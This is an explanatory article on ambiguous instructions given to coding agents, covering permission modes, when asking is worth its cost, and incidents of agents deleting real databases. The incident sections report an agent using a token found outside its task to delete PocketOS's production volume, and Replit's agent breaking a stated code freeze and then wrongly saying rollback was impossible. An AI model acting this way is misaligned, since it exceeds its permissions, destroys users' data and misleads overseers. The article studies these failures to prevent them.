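# Ambiguous instructions and unstated assumptions in work delegated to coding agents

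## What a delegated coding task leaves unsaid

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by itself, editing files and running commands until it judges the task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The user describes the task in ordinary language, often in a single sentence, and the agent may then take dozens of steps before the user looks at the result.

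An instruction is *underspecified* when it omits something the agent needs to do the task as the user intends, or states it ambiguously. An *unstated assumption* is something the user or the agent takes to be true without saying so. The two tend to occur together. For example, a developer may assume that the agent knows where the customers' data is, while the agent works as if the developer has a backup, and neither states the assumption.

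Suppose a developer at a small software company types the instruction "clean up the old staging database". Staging is a copy of a system where developers try out changes, and production is the live system that customers use. A colleague at the next desk might carry out the instruction without trouble, but an agent has much less information to work from and could do real damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which an agent working on a staging task for the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the production database.

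### The agent loop

The *harness* is the program around the model. It gives the model its tools, runs its commands, manages the text that the model works from and determines when to consult a person. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for OpenAI's agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and the user's sentence. The model then either writes a message for the user or requests a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model writes a message without requesting another tool call. Control then returns to the user, which ends what Bolin calls a turn.

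In the staging example, the model might begin with a command that lists the databases on the server. The harness runs it and returns three names: `staging`, `staging_old` and `staging_2024`. The model then asks for the tables in `staging_old`, sees that nobody has written to them for months, and proposes a command to delete the whole database. Each step follows from the output of the previous one, and the developer has typed only the six words of the original request.

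The model's only information about this particular company is what is in the prompt. If `staging_old` holds the only copy of last year's test results, but nobody typed that and no command printed it, that fact has no effect on the model's next step. Information the user did type can also be lost, because a prompt has a maximum length and in a long session the harness replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code this can remove the message in which a user stated a limit.

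The loop also acts on real files and servers. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and that the closing message comes afterwards. An agent that misreads a request may have already run a mistaken command by the time the user reads about it, while a chatbot with the same misreading would only produce a useless paragraph.

### Permission settings

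Every command passes through the harness, so the harness can ask the user before running one. A setting controls how often it asks. Ji and colleagues describe a range from confirmation of each action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to fully autonomous execution. Claude Code's modes, listed in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, cover that range.

| Mode in Claude Code | What runs without a request to the user |
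| :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reading only |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the working folder |
| Plan | Reading and exploratory commands; edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything that a second model, the classifier, does not block |
| Don't ask | Reading and whatever the user approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
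| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

In recent versions, according to Anthropic, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings that control what Codex can do without asking. The sandbox mode limits commands to reading, lets them write within the project folder, or gives them full access. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask first. Common policies include *untrusted*, which makes Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set; *on-request*, which lets it work freely inside the sandbox and ask when it needs to go further; and *never*, which removes the requests. Whether Codex asks before a deletion depends on both settings. If Codex may write in the project folder and the policy is on-request, it has to ask before deleting a staging database on a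 remote server, because the command needs the network. If the database is an ordinary file in the project folder, Codex can delete it without asking.

In Claude Code, the harness enforces permission rules. Anthropic explains that instructions in the user's message or in CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions, shape what the model tries to do but don't change those rules. "Don't delete anything" is therefore a request to the model, while a rule that denies the delete command blocks it even if the model tries to run it. Auto mode blurs this distinction somewhat, because its classifier also blocks actions that match limits the user has stated in conversation.

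### Goal, target, context and constraints

The *goal* is the result the user wants, together with the standard for deciding whether it has been reached. "Clean up" fits several goals. The developer may want to delete the whole database, delete only the leftover test records, drop the tables that no program uses any more, or keep everything and free some disk space. Each of these goals is reasonable, and each requires different commands.

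The *target* is the object the agent is to act on. On the company's server, "old" could refer to the database with that word in its name or to the one with an earlier year in its name. It could even mean `staging` itself, if the team is about to replace it. Ji and colleagues treat the certainty of the target as a separate dimension, defined by how uniquely the instruction identifies the object. Their examples of phrases that match several candidates include "the old one".

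*Context* covers the facts about the surroundings that determine what an action will do. Staging may share a storage volume with production. There may be no backup, or it may be on the same volume as the data. Another team's nightly tests may read from the database. These facts don't change what the developer wants, but they affect the *blast radius*, which is how much, and how many people, an action affects if it is a mistake. For example, the same command can delete a database on an isolated machine or on a shared server.

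*Constraints* are limits on how the agent may do the task. For example, the agent may be allowed to move data to an archive but not delete it, or the developer may expect a report of what the agent found before it changes anything. An agent can reach the goal and still break a constraint, for instance by deleting the right database before anyone has seen the report. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures *completion*, whether the requested work got done, separately from *compliance*, whether the agent kept within the constraints while doing it.

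Researchers define these categories slightly differently. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, use goal, constraint, input and context. Input includes the data source, file, system or tool, and one of their examples is a request to run an analysis on "the customer table" that does not identify the database. Huang and colleagues put such things under context. The two groups also define "constraint" differently. Pu and colleagues include thresholds and filters, so the number of months that makes a record "old" would be a constraint. Huang and colleagues limit the term to permitted actions, rules on access and approval, and things that the agent must preserve. Under that narrower definition, the cut-off age is part of the goal.

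### Ambiguous and missing information

Information is *ambiguous* when the instruction allows several reasonable readings, and *missing* when the instruction leaves out a needed fact or limit. In the staging example, "clean up" and "old" are ambiguous. Whether a backup exists and whether the agent has permission to delete are missing.

An agent may notice an ambiguous word because it is in the text, but a missing condition may leave no trace. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request to find all users between the ages of 18 and 34. Without the age range, it becomes a request to find all users, which is complete and sensible but means something else. Nobody could tell from the wording that a condition was missing. Likewise, the staging instruction gives an agent no sign that the developer forgot to add "but keep the billing tables".

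Whether a phrase is ambiguous can depend on the system as well as the wording. "The old staging database" is clear on a server with only one staging database, but the developer's server has three. An agent that picks the first matching name without listing the databases won't notice the ambiguity.

Researchers use these terms differently. Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for missing information and treat "semantic ambiguity" as a separate case. Ji and colleagues use the word for any instruction that tells an agent too little for it to be confident about what to do, a definition that covers both cases.

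It also matters whether the agent notices the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that search the literature and write reports, distinguishes whether an agent recognises that a query lacks something from what it does next. An agent that lists the databases, recognises two plausible candidates and picks `staging_old` has noticed the gap. An agent that sees the word "old" in a name and looks no further has not, although both may run the same command. The user can overlook a gap too. If the developer doesn't know that staging and production share a volume, she cannot mention it, and she may give a wrong answer when the agent asks.

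### What an agent can do about a gap

An agent can look up what it lacks, ask the user, state an assumption and proceed, or guess silently.

The agent looks things up with read-only commands. A configuration file may show which database the staging application connects to, the server's storage settings may show whether production uses the same volume, and a backup service usually keeps a list of its copies. This works for facts that someone has recorded where the agent can reach them. The developer's wishes are rarely recorded there, unless she or a colleague has put them in the project's standing instructions. Wen and colleagues say that agents on long tasks have to decide whether further interaction with the environment can settle an uncertainty or whether the information has to come from the user.

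The agent can ask the user whether to remove all of `staging_old` or only the test records in it, and wait for the answer.

An agent that states an assumption continues without waiting for a reply. For example, it writes that it takes "the old staging database" to mean `staging_old` and that it will delete it. A developer who is watching can interrupt if this statement comes before the deletion, but if it comes in the closing message, she learns which assumption the agent made only after the database is gone.

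An agent that guesses silently runs the same command without mentioning the choice. Its closing message may read "I cleaned up the old staging database", which is true under every reading of the instruction. A guess counts as silent whether or not the agent noticed the gap, and the user often cannot tell from the result whether it did.

In practice, an agent may combine these responses, looking up what it can and asking about the rest. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of how agents carry out everyday tasks such as planning a trip, includes two patterns besides asking and making flagged or unflagged assumptions. In one, the agent gives an answer that depends on the missing information and asks for that information at the same time. In the other, it leaves out the part of the request that it lacks information for, without explanation. A coding agent would fit the second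 pattern if it tidied `staging_old`, skipped `staging_2024` because it could not tell whether the instruction covered it, and reported the job as finished.

Declining the task is possible as well. Ji and colleagues count refusal and deferment as forms of inaction separate from a request for clarification.

### Clarifying questions and approval requests

An agent asks a *clarifying question* to get a fact or preference that it needs from the user for the task. It makes an *approval request* so that the user can allow or refuse a specific action before the agent takes it. In its guide for developers who build applications on Claude, Anthropic illustrates the difference with an agent that needs to know which database to use for a new project and one that needs permission before deleting files. In both cases the agent pauses until the user responds.

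The harness raises an approval request when no rule or setting has already allowed the action, whether or not the model is uncertain. The model raises a clarifying question by calling a tool for that purpose, which depends on the model detecting a gap. A question can also arrive without the tool, since the message that closes a turn can be a follow-up question, as Bolin notes.

Approval requests and clarifying questions also take different replies. The user answers an approval request with a yes or a no, and may also be able to edit the command before it runs or refuse it with a reason that is passed to the model. Claude's format allows up to four clarifying questions at a time, each with two to four options, and the application can add a free-text field.

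For the staging database, an approval request would show the developer the command that deletes `staging_old`. She could object to the name, but she could not tell from the command that the agent is relying on a backup. The agent could ask her whether a backup exists. Her answer would not authorise the deletion, so in Manual mode the harness would still request approval for it.

Permission settings affect clarifying questions as well as approval requests. Anthropic notes that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask questions, though Claude still asks when the user's prompt relies on its doing so. In don't-ask mode, the harness denies use of the question tool. Bypass mode drops nearly all approval requests, but clarifying questions still go to the user.

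Some requests fall between the two. An agent may ask for permission in its own words when no rule requires it to, for example by writing "Shall I delete `staging_old`?" Huang and colleagues count an explicit request of this kind as clarification, whether the agent asks for information or for permission.

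## Theory: why people leave things unsaid, and when a question is worth its cost

A developer who types "clean up the old staging database" leaves a lot unsaid, as does anyone who asks a colleague for help. Research on ordinary conversation suggests that this is usually efficient, and helps explain why the same instruction can lead to mistakes when given to an agent.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, described talk as a cooperative activity with some common purpose that participants recognise. According to his *cooperative principle*, speakers contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the exchange. He grouped the maxims under this principle into four categories. Quantity means giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Quality means saying only what one believes and has evidence for. Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear, brief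 and orderly. Grice saw similar expectations in practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects to be handed four, not two or six.

Listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims, so they can infer things that nobody said. In one of Grice's examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison would be pointless unless it hinted at something, perhaps that the friend is easily tempted. Listeners can draw similar inferences from silence. If the staging request doesn't mention the billing tables, a colleague may conclude that they need no special care, since the developer would otherwise have mentioned them.

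Such inferences depend on what the two people already share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this *common ground*, defined as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. People add to it by looking for evidence that a partner has understood, such as a nod or a relevant reply. They aim for a mutual belief that the partner has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, not for perfect understanding.

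People also try to minimize the total effort a conversation takes from everyone in it. Clark and Brennan take this principle of least collaborative effort from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). A rough description followed by a quick question can take two people less work than a perfect description. One speaker, who had to identify an abstract figure for a partner, called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", in a questioning tone that invited a correction. The developer's short instruction saves effort in the same way. Listing everything she assumed about backups, storage and other teams would take longer than the job, and a colleague would already know most of it.

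### What an agent new to the project lacks

A colleague at the next desk probably remembers why there are three staging databases. If he is unsure which one the developer delegating the work means, he can ask her in a few seconds, and she can stop him if she sees him open the wrong one.

At the start of a session, an agent has only its prompt instead of this shared history, and the developer cannot easily tell what the prompt includes. Clark and Brennan point out that speakers sometimes know too little about a listener to phrase a message properly, and then depend on the listener to confirm or correct it. An agent that starts work immediately skips that step. It may also assume, as a colleague would, that the billing tables don't matter because the developer didn't mention them, when she had forgotten them or thought the agent knew.

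Misunderstandings are harder to repair in writing than face to face. People talking in person share a setting and hear each other's words as they are spoken. Email lacks both features, although it lets people revise and reread messages. A session with a coding agent is like a typed conversation while the developer is watching, and like email once she leaves. Clark and Brennan argue that when messages are delayed, it takes a great deal of effort for the other person to correct a misunderstanding, and that some repairs are impossible in any case. For example, if an agent deletes a database that has no backup, the data can't be recovered.

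The agent's one advantage is that its effort is little burden to the developer, who can do something else while it spends ten minutes reading configuration files. The principle of least joint effort therefore still favours a short instruction, provided the agent looks up what a colleague would have remembered.

People also want more confirmation when more is at stake. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of two men arranging to meet at a restaurant. If one of them will be at the bar anyway and punctuality matters little, he needs less evidence that the other has understood. Decision theory offers a way to calculate how much confirmation is worth having.

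### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out twelve principles for software that sometimes acts on its own and sometimes leaves the initiative to the user. Several fit coding agents closely. A system should consider its uncertainty about the user's goals and weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting. It should ask about key uncertainties, while taking into account that needless questions bother the user, and its designers should limit the harm from poor guesses. Horvitz preferred that an uncertain system do less but do it correctly.

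His test system, LookOut, helped people schedule meetings from their email in Microsoft Outlook. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. When it couldn't identify a day and time, it showed the whole week so the user could choose.

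LookOut chose the option with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Acting is best if the user wants the service and worst if she doesn't. Asking is a little worse than acting if she wants it and usually much better if she doesn't. Horvitz showed that this produces two thresholds for the probability that she wants the service. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The thresholds vary with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on another task, so the probability must be higher before the system acts.

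### The value of an answer

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when a language-model agent should ask a question. The agent first estimates the expected utility of its best action under its current beliefs. It then finds the expected utility of the best action after each possible answer to a question, and averages these utilities, weighted by how likely each answer is. The question's value is this average minus the first estimate. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

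For a single assumption, the calculation needs only three numbers. Let p be the probability that the assumption is right, L the loss if the agent acts on it and it is wrong, and c the cost of a question. An agent that proceeds has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. An agent that asks pays c and, if the answer is reliable, avoids the loss. Asking therefore pays when

(1 − p)L > c

This is also Horvitz's upper threshold when a question costs the same whatever the answer. The agent should act without asking only if p is greater than 1 − c/L.

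The rule assumes that the user's answer is reliable. Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, call an expert's information perfect if it is always correct, but a real user may be mistaken. If a question exposes a false assumption only with probability r, its value falls to r(1 − p)L. The rule also leaves out the work of changing course after the answer, such as making a missing backup.

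A question has no value if no answer to it could change the agent's decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models ask about the facts that matter, using 43 planning tasks. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so an agent that knows everything else gains nothing by asking about it. Across the tasks, four models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't, so they chose questions only slightly better than if they had asked indiscriminately. However, the tasks involved routing and scheduling, not programming.

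The value of a clarifying question also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking in the middle of a task as a value-of-information problem, and notes that the theory predicts this effect. For example, a question about the backup is worth much more before the agent deletes `staging_old` than after.

### A missing backup and a file name

Suppose the agent is about to delete `staging_old` because it assumes a backup exists. The numbers in this example are invented. The backup is missing with probability 0.05, and losing the data would mean 2,400 minutes of lost time, or a 40-hour working week. The agent can check the backup service's list of copies, which takes 1 minute, or ask the developer, which takes 5. Each method fails to reveal a missing backup one time in ten, and the two fail independently.

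| What the agent does before deleting | Cost of finding out (minutes) | Remaining expected loss (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Proceeds on the assumption | 0 | 0.05 × 2,400 = 120 | 120 |
| Checks | 1 | 0.05 × 0.1 × 2,400 = 12 | 13 |
| Asks | 5 | 0.05 × 0.1 × 2,400 = 12 | 17 |
| Checks and asks | 6 | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 2,400 = 1.2 | 7.2 |

Proceeding without checking or asking loses by far the most time on average, even though the assumption is right 95% of the time. The check is quicker than the question, but the question is still worth asking after a check that finds nothing wrong, because it takes 5 minutes and removes most of the remaining expected loss of 12 minutes. If the answer were perfectly reliable, a five-minute question would save time on average unless the agent was already more than 99.8% sure of the backup.

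Now suppose the agent has to name a new file. It has a 70% chance of guessing the name the developer wants, and a wrong name takes 6 minutes to change. If it proceeds without asking, the expected time spent fixing the name is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 minutes, so a question that takes 5 minutes would waste her time.

The agent is much less sure of the file name than of the backup, yet only the backup is worth asking about. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below 90% would wrongly ask about the file name and fail to ask about the backup. Dong and colleagues criticise such fixed confidence thresholds for not accounting for the stakes. In experiments, agents tend to ask about a missing target but not about an unmentioned danger.

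The estimate of c is uncertain too. Five minutes may cover reading and answering a question, but a developer who loses her concentration can need far longer to recover. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) restate Horvitz's principles for coding agents, which can notify the developer, ask a question, draft something, or stay silent. They compared five deployed agents using public material and found no documented method for calculating the cost of an interruption. The companies may have unpublished methods, but a user cannot assume that her agent weighs her time this way.

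In expected minutes, one lost week also equals many small delays that add up to a week. A small company might consider the lost week worse if the lost data put a contract at risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes this risk-neutral measure from measures that account for attitudes to risk. A developer who particularly fears a large loss could set L higher than the repair time alone.

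### Assumptions the agent does not know it is making

The rule applies only to doubts the agent has considered. If the agent has never considered that the backup might be missing, it in effect sets p to 1. The expected loss is then zero however large L is, so under the rule no question is worth asking.

Estimating these probabilities with a language model doesn't remove the problem. Dong and colleagues have the model assign probabilities to a set of candidates, such as 15 diseases in a diagnosis task. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have the model itself propose the possible intentions behind a request, five at a time in their question-answering experiment. Either approach can help an agent choose between the possibilities on its list, but if every one of them takes the backup for granted, the calculation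 gives no reason to ask about it. This follows from how the methods work, and neither group measured how often it happens.

More reasoning may not help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer, and found that they generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. The researchers attribute this to the models spending the extra effort on formulating a better answer rather than on checking whether they need more information. The tests used simulated users and included no programming tasks, so they show only that longer reasoning doesn't reliably produce more questions.

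Overconfidence has a similar effect to an unnoticed assumption. If the true probability of a missing backup is 0.05 but the agent estimates it at 0.001, it calculates an expected loss of 2.4 minutes instead of 120 and decides that a five-minute question isn't worthwhile.

One way around the problem is to require checks before certain actions, whether or not the agent suspects anything. For example, a developer could require it to look for a recent backup before every deletion. Even if only one deletion in a thousand lacked a backup, the one-minute check in the example would save an average of 0.9 × 0.001 × 2,400 = 2.16 minutes, which is more than the time it takes. But somebody still has to think of backups when writing the requirement, and a fixed list of checks won't cover a danger that nobody foresaw.

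### Wrong and careless answers

A question also fails to correct the agent's false belief when the user shares it. A developer may answer "yes, we have nightly backups" because she set them up last year, unaware that they stopped working in March. She and the agent then have common ground in Clark and Brennan's sense, which includes mutual beliefs, even though this belief is false.

The worked example assumed that the check and the question fail independently. Suppose instead that the service's list still shows a copy that nobody can restore, and that the developer consults the same list before she answers. The two methods then always miss the problem together. Using both comes to 6 + 12 = 18 minutes, which is worse than 13 for the check alone. A trial restore of the backup would be more informative than asking a developer who relies on the same list.

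Users may also answer carelessly, especially if an agent asks about every file name and they get used to approving its suggestions. In the rule, frequent questions would lower r for all later questions, including the one about the backup. If the developer always said "yes" without thinking, the question would reveal nothing, and the total would be 125 minutes with the question and 120 without it. An agent that asks only about high-stakes decisions might therefore get better answers.

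Some evidence suggests that people give incomplete answers, though it doesn't show that frequent questions are the cause. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people held facts that a planning agent needed. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, the people's replies left out the correcting fact 43% of the time, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. If the developer's answer about the backup had the same 43% chance of missing the problem, the expected time lost by asking would rise from 17 minutes to 56.6. Asking would still be much better than proceeding, but much worse than running the check.

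### When to act first

A coding agent can learn what a developer wants by showing her a draft. A developer who sees a draft of a report page may notice at once that she wanted a different layout, even if she couldn't have described it beforehand. If the change takes two minutes, answering a list of questions about layout would have taken her longer than correcting the mistake.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and then learning from the user's correction. In a question-answering experiment where a simulated user could correct answers afterward, the method asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, even counting the corrections, while the comparison methods needed more. The result supports acting first when a correction takes the user little time or effort and the mistake does no harm in the meantime.

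Coding work often meets these conditions. An edit to a file under version control, which keeps earlier versions, is usually easy to reverse. But the user still has to notice the mistake, and reversing it can become harder over time. Renaming a poorly named file takes a few minutes on the first day, but much longer once other programs refer to it.

An agent can sometimes replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. It could rename the database `staging_old` instead of deleting it, report the new name, and leave the deletion until the developer has had time to object. If restoring the name takes 10 minutes and no other system needs the database in the meantime, a 5% chance of error means an average loss of half a minute, and the agent can go ahead without asking. If another team's nightly tests read from `staging_old`, even renaming it could break them, so the agent would first need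 to find out who uses it.

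## Incidents in which an agent acted on a wrong assumption

The deletion of `staging_old` is an invented example, but agents have deleted real databases in much the same way. Some of the people who lost data published detailed accounts of what they had asked for and what they had assumed. Readers can look in these accounts for the point where a check or a question would have prevented the loss.

### PocketOS: a staging task that reached production

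On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. About 30 hours later, when three months of data were still missing, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

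By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found a credential, such as a password or key, that didn't match what the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage space in which PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, keeps a database. It needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to send commands to Railway, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It sent a single `volumeDelete` command, and Railway deleted the volume without asking anyone to confirm. Crane says this took nine seconds.

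Crane wrongly assumed that the token he had created to add and remove web domains could not delete production data. He also seems to have relied on Railway's backups of the volume, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. If the agent's later explanation is accurate, it assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging.

The agent had its first good chance to ask a question when it found the mismatched credential. If it had reported the problem and asked how to resolve it, it would have had no reason to look for a token. It had another chance just before the deletion. The token gave access to the whole account, so the agent could probably have looked up which environment used the volume. It could also have asked Crane for permission to delete the volume, and he would have had good reason to refuse, because the task didn't require deleting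 anything. Asking about backups would have been less useful, because Crane didn't know that they would disappear with the volume and might well have answered that he had some.

Crane doesn't quote the instruction he gave, and press accounts of the task differ. In Tom's Guide's *I guessed instead of verifying*, the team asked the agent to resolve a minor issue in staging, which fits Crane's post. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes a company that was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than keeping it in a test environment. Java Companion's *How Claude Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds* describes the task as a database migration. The task affects what kind of mistake this was, because an agent told to migrate a database might have to work out which old data it may remove, while Crane's agent, by his account,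 had no instruction that involved removing data.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the command and agrees with Crane that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab lists several narrower types, including tokens for a single project. PocketOS's token was the broadest type, with access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, the user had a far more powerful token than he realised.

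The two also differ about the backups. Crane concluded that they had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster-recovery backups at another site, whether or not the customer has asked for any, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while customers were arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back. Accounts that rely only on Crane's first post therefore describe the loss as permanent, although it lasted days.

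Railway has since changed its API so that a customer can undo a deletion for 48 hours. Its dashboard already allowed this, and at least one earlier customer had learned of the difference only after deleting production data. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a post on Railway's forum, a user described a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, the user had deleted the one that held the production data, using the same `volumeDelete` command. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied, in *Postgress volume lost*, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. People can evidently pick the wrong volume too, and the lack of a delay made the mistake more harmful whether a person or an agent made it.

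### DataTalks.Club: an approved command and a swapped file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the system that held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings. Grigorev had asked it to help move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives a timeline of the evening, and he added further details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

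The accident involved Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, such as databases and networks, from a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a *state file*. If this file is empty, Terraform acts as if nothing exists yet and offers to create everything in the description. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything recorded in the state file.

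Claude Code advised Grigorev to set up the new website separately. He decided to add it to the course platform's infrastructure instead, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers and assumed that the state file was online, but it was still on the old machine. Without that file, Terraform started to build a second copy of everything. In the interview, Grigorev recalls that Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. The work had begun before he could react, because he was running Claude Code in the mode that skips permission requests.

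Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to find and delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive containing the original state file from his old computer, so that the agent could tell new resources from old ones. The agent unpacked the archive in the working folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, but Grigorev didn't notice.

| Point in the evening | What the state file recorded | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
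| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Before the first run on the new computer | Nothing | Nothing |
| After Grigorev stopped the run | The new duplicates | The new duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The real course platform | The real course platform |

The agent then had trouble deleting some of the duplicates and proposed `terraform destroy`. It argued that removing them with Terraform would be simpler because Terraform had created them. That argument would have been sound before the agent unpacked the archive. Grigorev still believed that the state file listed only duplicates, so he found the argument logical and let the command run.

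Here the agent did announce what it was about to do. According to the written account, Grigorev didn't stop it. In the interview, he recalls that Claude suggested the command and he agreed. Either way, asking him "Shall I run `terraform destroy`?" wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because he would have said yes. He needed to see which resources the command would delete. Terraform can print that list without deleting anything, and the production database would have been on it.

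Grigorev says in the interview that he had told the agent not to touch production and to show him the list of resources before deleting them. In his earlier written account, he mentions only asking it to leave the existing infrastructure alone. If he did ask for a list, the agent didn't show him a new one when it changed its method, and he approved the new method without insisting on one.

He also assumed that he could restore the previous night's backup, but AWS had deleted the automatic backups together with the database. He upgraded to a more expensive support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account. They restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the tables contained 1,943,200 rows.

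Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude. He has since set up a nightly job that restores a backup to a new database and queries it to confirm that the data can be recovered. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

### Replit: an instruction the agent did not follow

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an app with the agent on Replit, an online development platform. According to a Fast Company interview with Replit's chief executive that appears in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin asked for a front end for a database of business contacts, then told the agent to freeze the code. The agent erased the database during the freeze. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

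In messages to Lemkin quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push`, a command that changes a database's structure to match the code. It said it had thought this would be safe because another tool had reported no changes. It also acknowledged that `replit.md`, a file of standing instructions, prohibited further changes without explicit permission. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

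Lemkin had already stated the limit, and the agent did not comply with it. Asking whether it could run the command would only have made him repeat an instruction he had given many times. The harness could have enforced the freeze by blocking database commands, even if the model had concluded they were safe. SaaStr reports that Replit offered no way to do this. Fortune (2025) describes the freeze as a measure to prevent changes to production, but the freeze seems to have existed only as text for the model to follow.

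An unstated assumption still made the damage worse. Lemkin's team had never considered that the preview version of the app might use the same database as the live version. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* confirms that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time. An agent could have pointed this out when it first connected the preview to the database, days before the freeze. Replit has since separated the development and live databases, and according to its documentation, changes during development don't directly modify live data.

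After the deletion, the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried one the next day, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr says that the agent had no access to this documentation, so it should have said it didn't know. Its confident answer could have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and started over. According to heise online, the app was a demonstration, but the data were real, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

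### Missing instructions and broken ones

The remedy depends on whether the agent lacked an instruction or failed to follow one. In Replit's case, more instructions would probably have had little effect, since Lemkin had repeated himself eleven times. At DataTalks.Club, neither the user nor the agent knew which infrastructure the state file now described, though either could have looked it up in a file.

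The PocketOS incident has elements of both. Nobody had told the agent which environment used the volume or what the token was for. But Crane says he had configured explicit safety rules for the project, and in a later message the agent quoted one rule against guessing and another against destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Read literally, the second rule didn't apply, because Git is a version control program and the agent's command went to a hosting company. But the rule's purpose is easy to recognise, and both Crane and the agent treated it as if it did apply.

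Some destructive actions result from a faulty command rather than a gap in the instructions or a disregarded limit. Docker, a company that makes tools for running software in isolation, describes a user who asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project. The agent ran a command to delete three project folders, but it ended in `~/`, which stands for the user's home directory. The command erased the user's documents, downloads and application data. "Clean up" is ambiguous, but no reading of it includes the home directory, and asking the user what it meant would not have fixed the command. A user who had to approve the command could have caught the error, but only by noticing the `~/` at the end.

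### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

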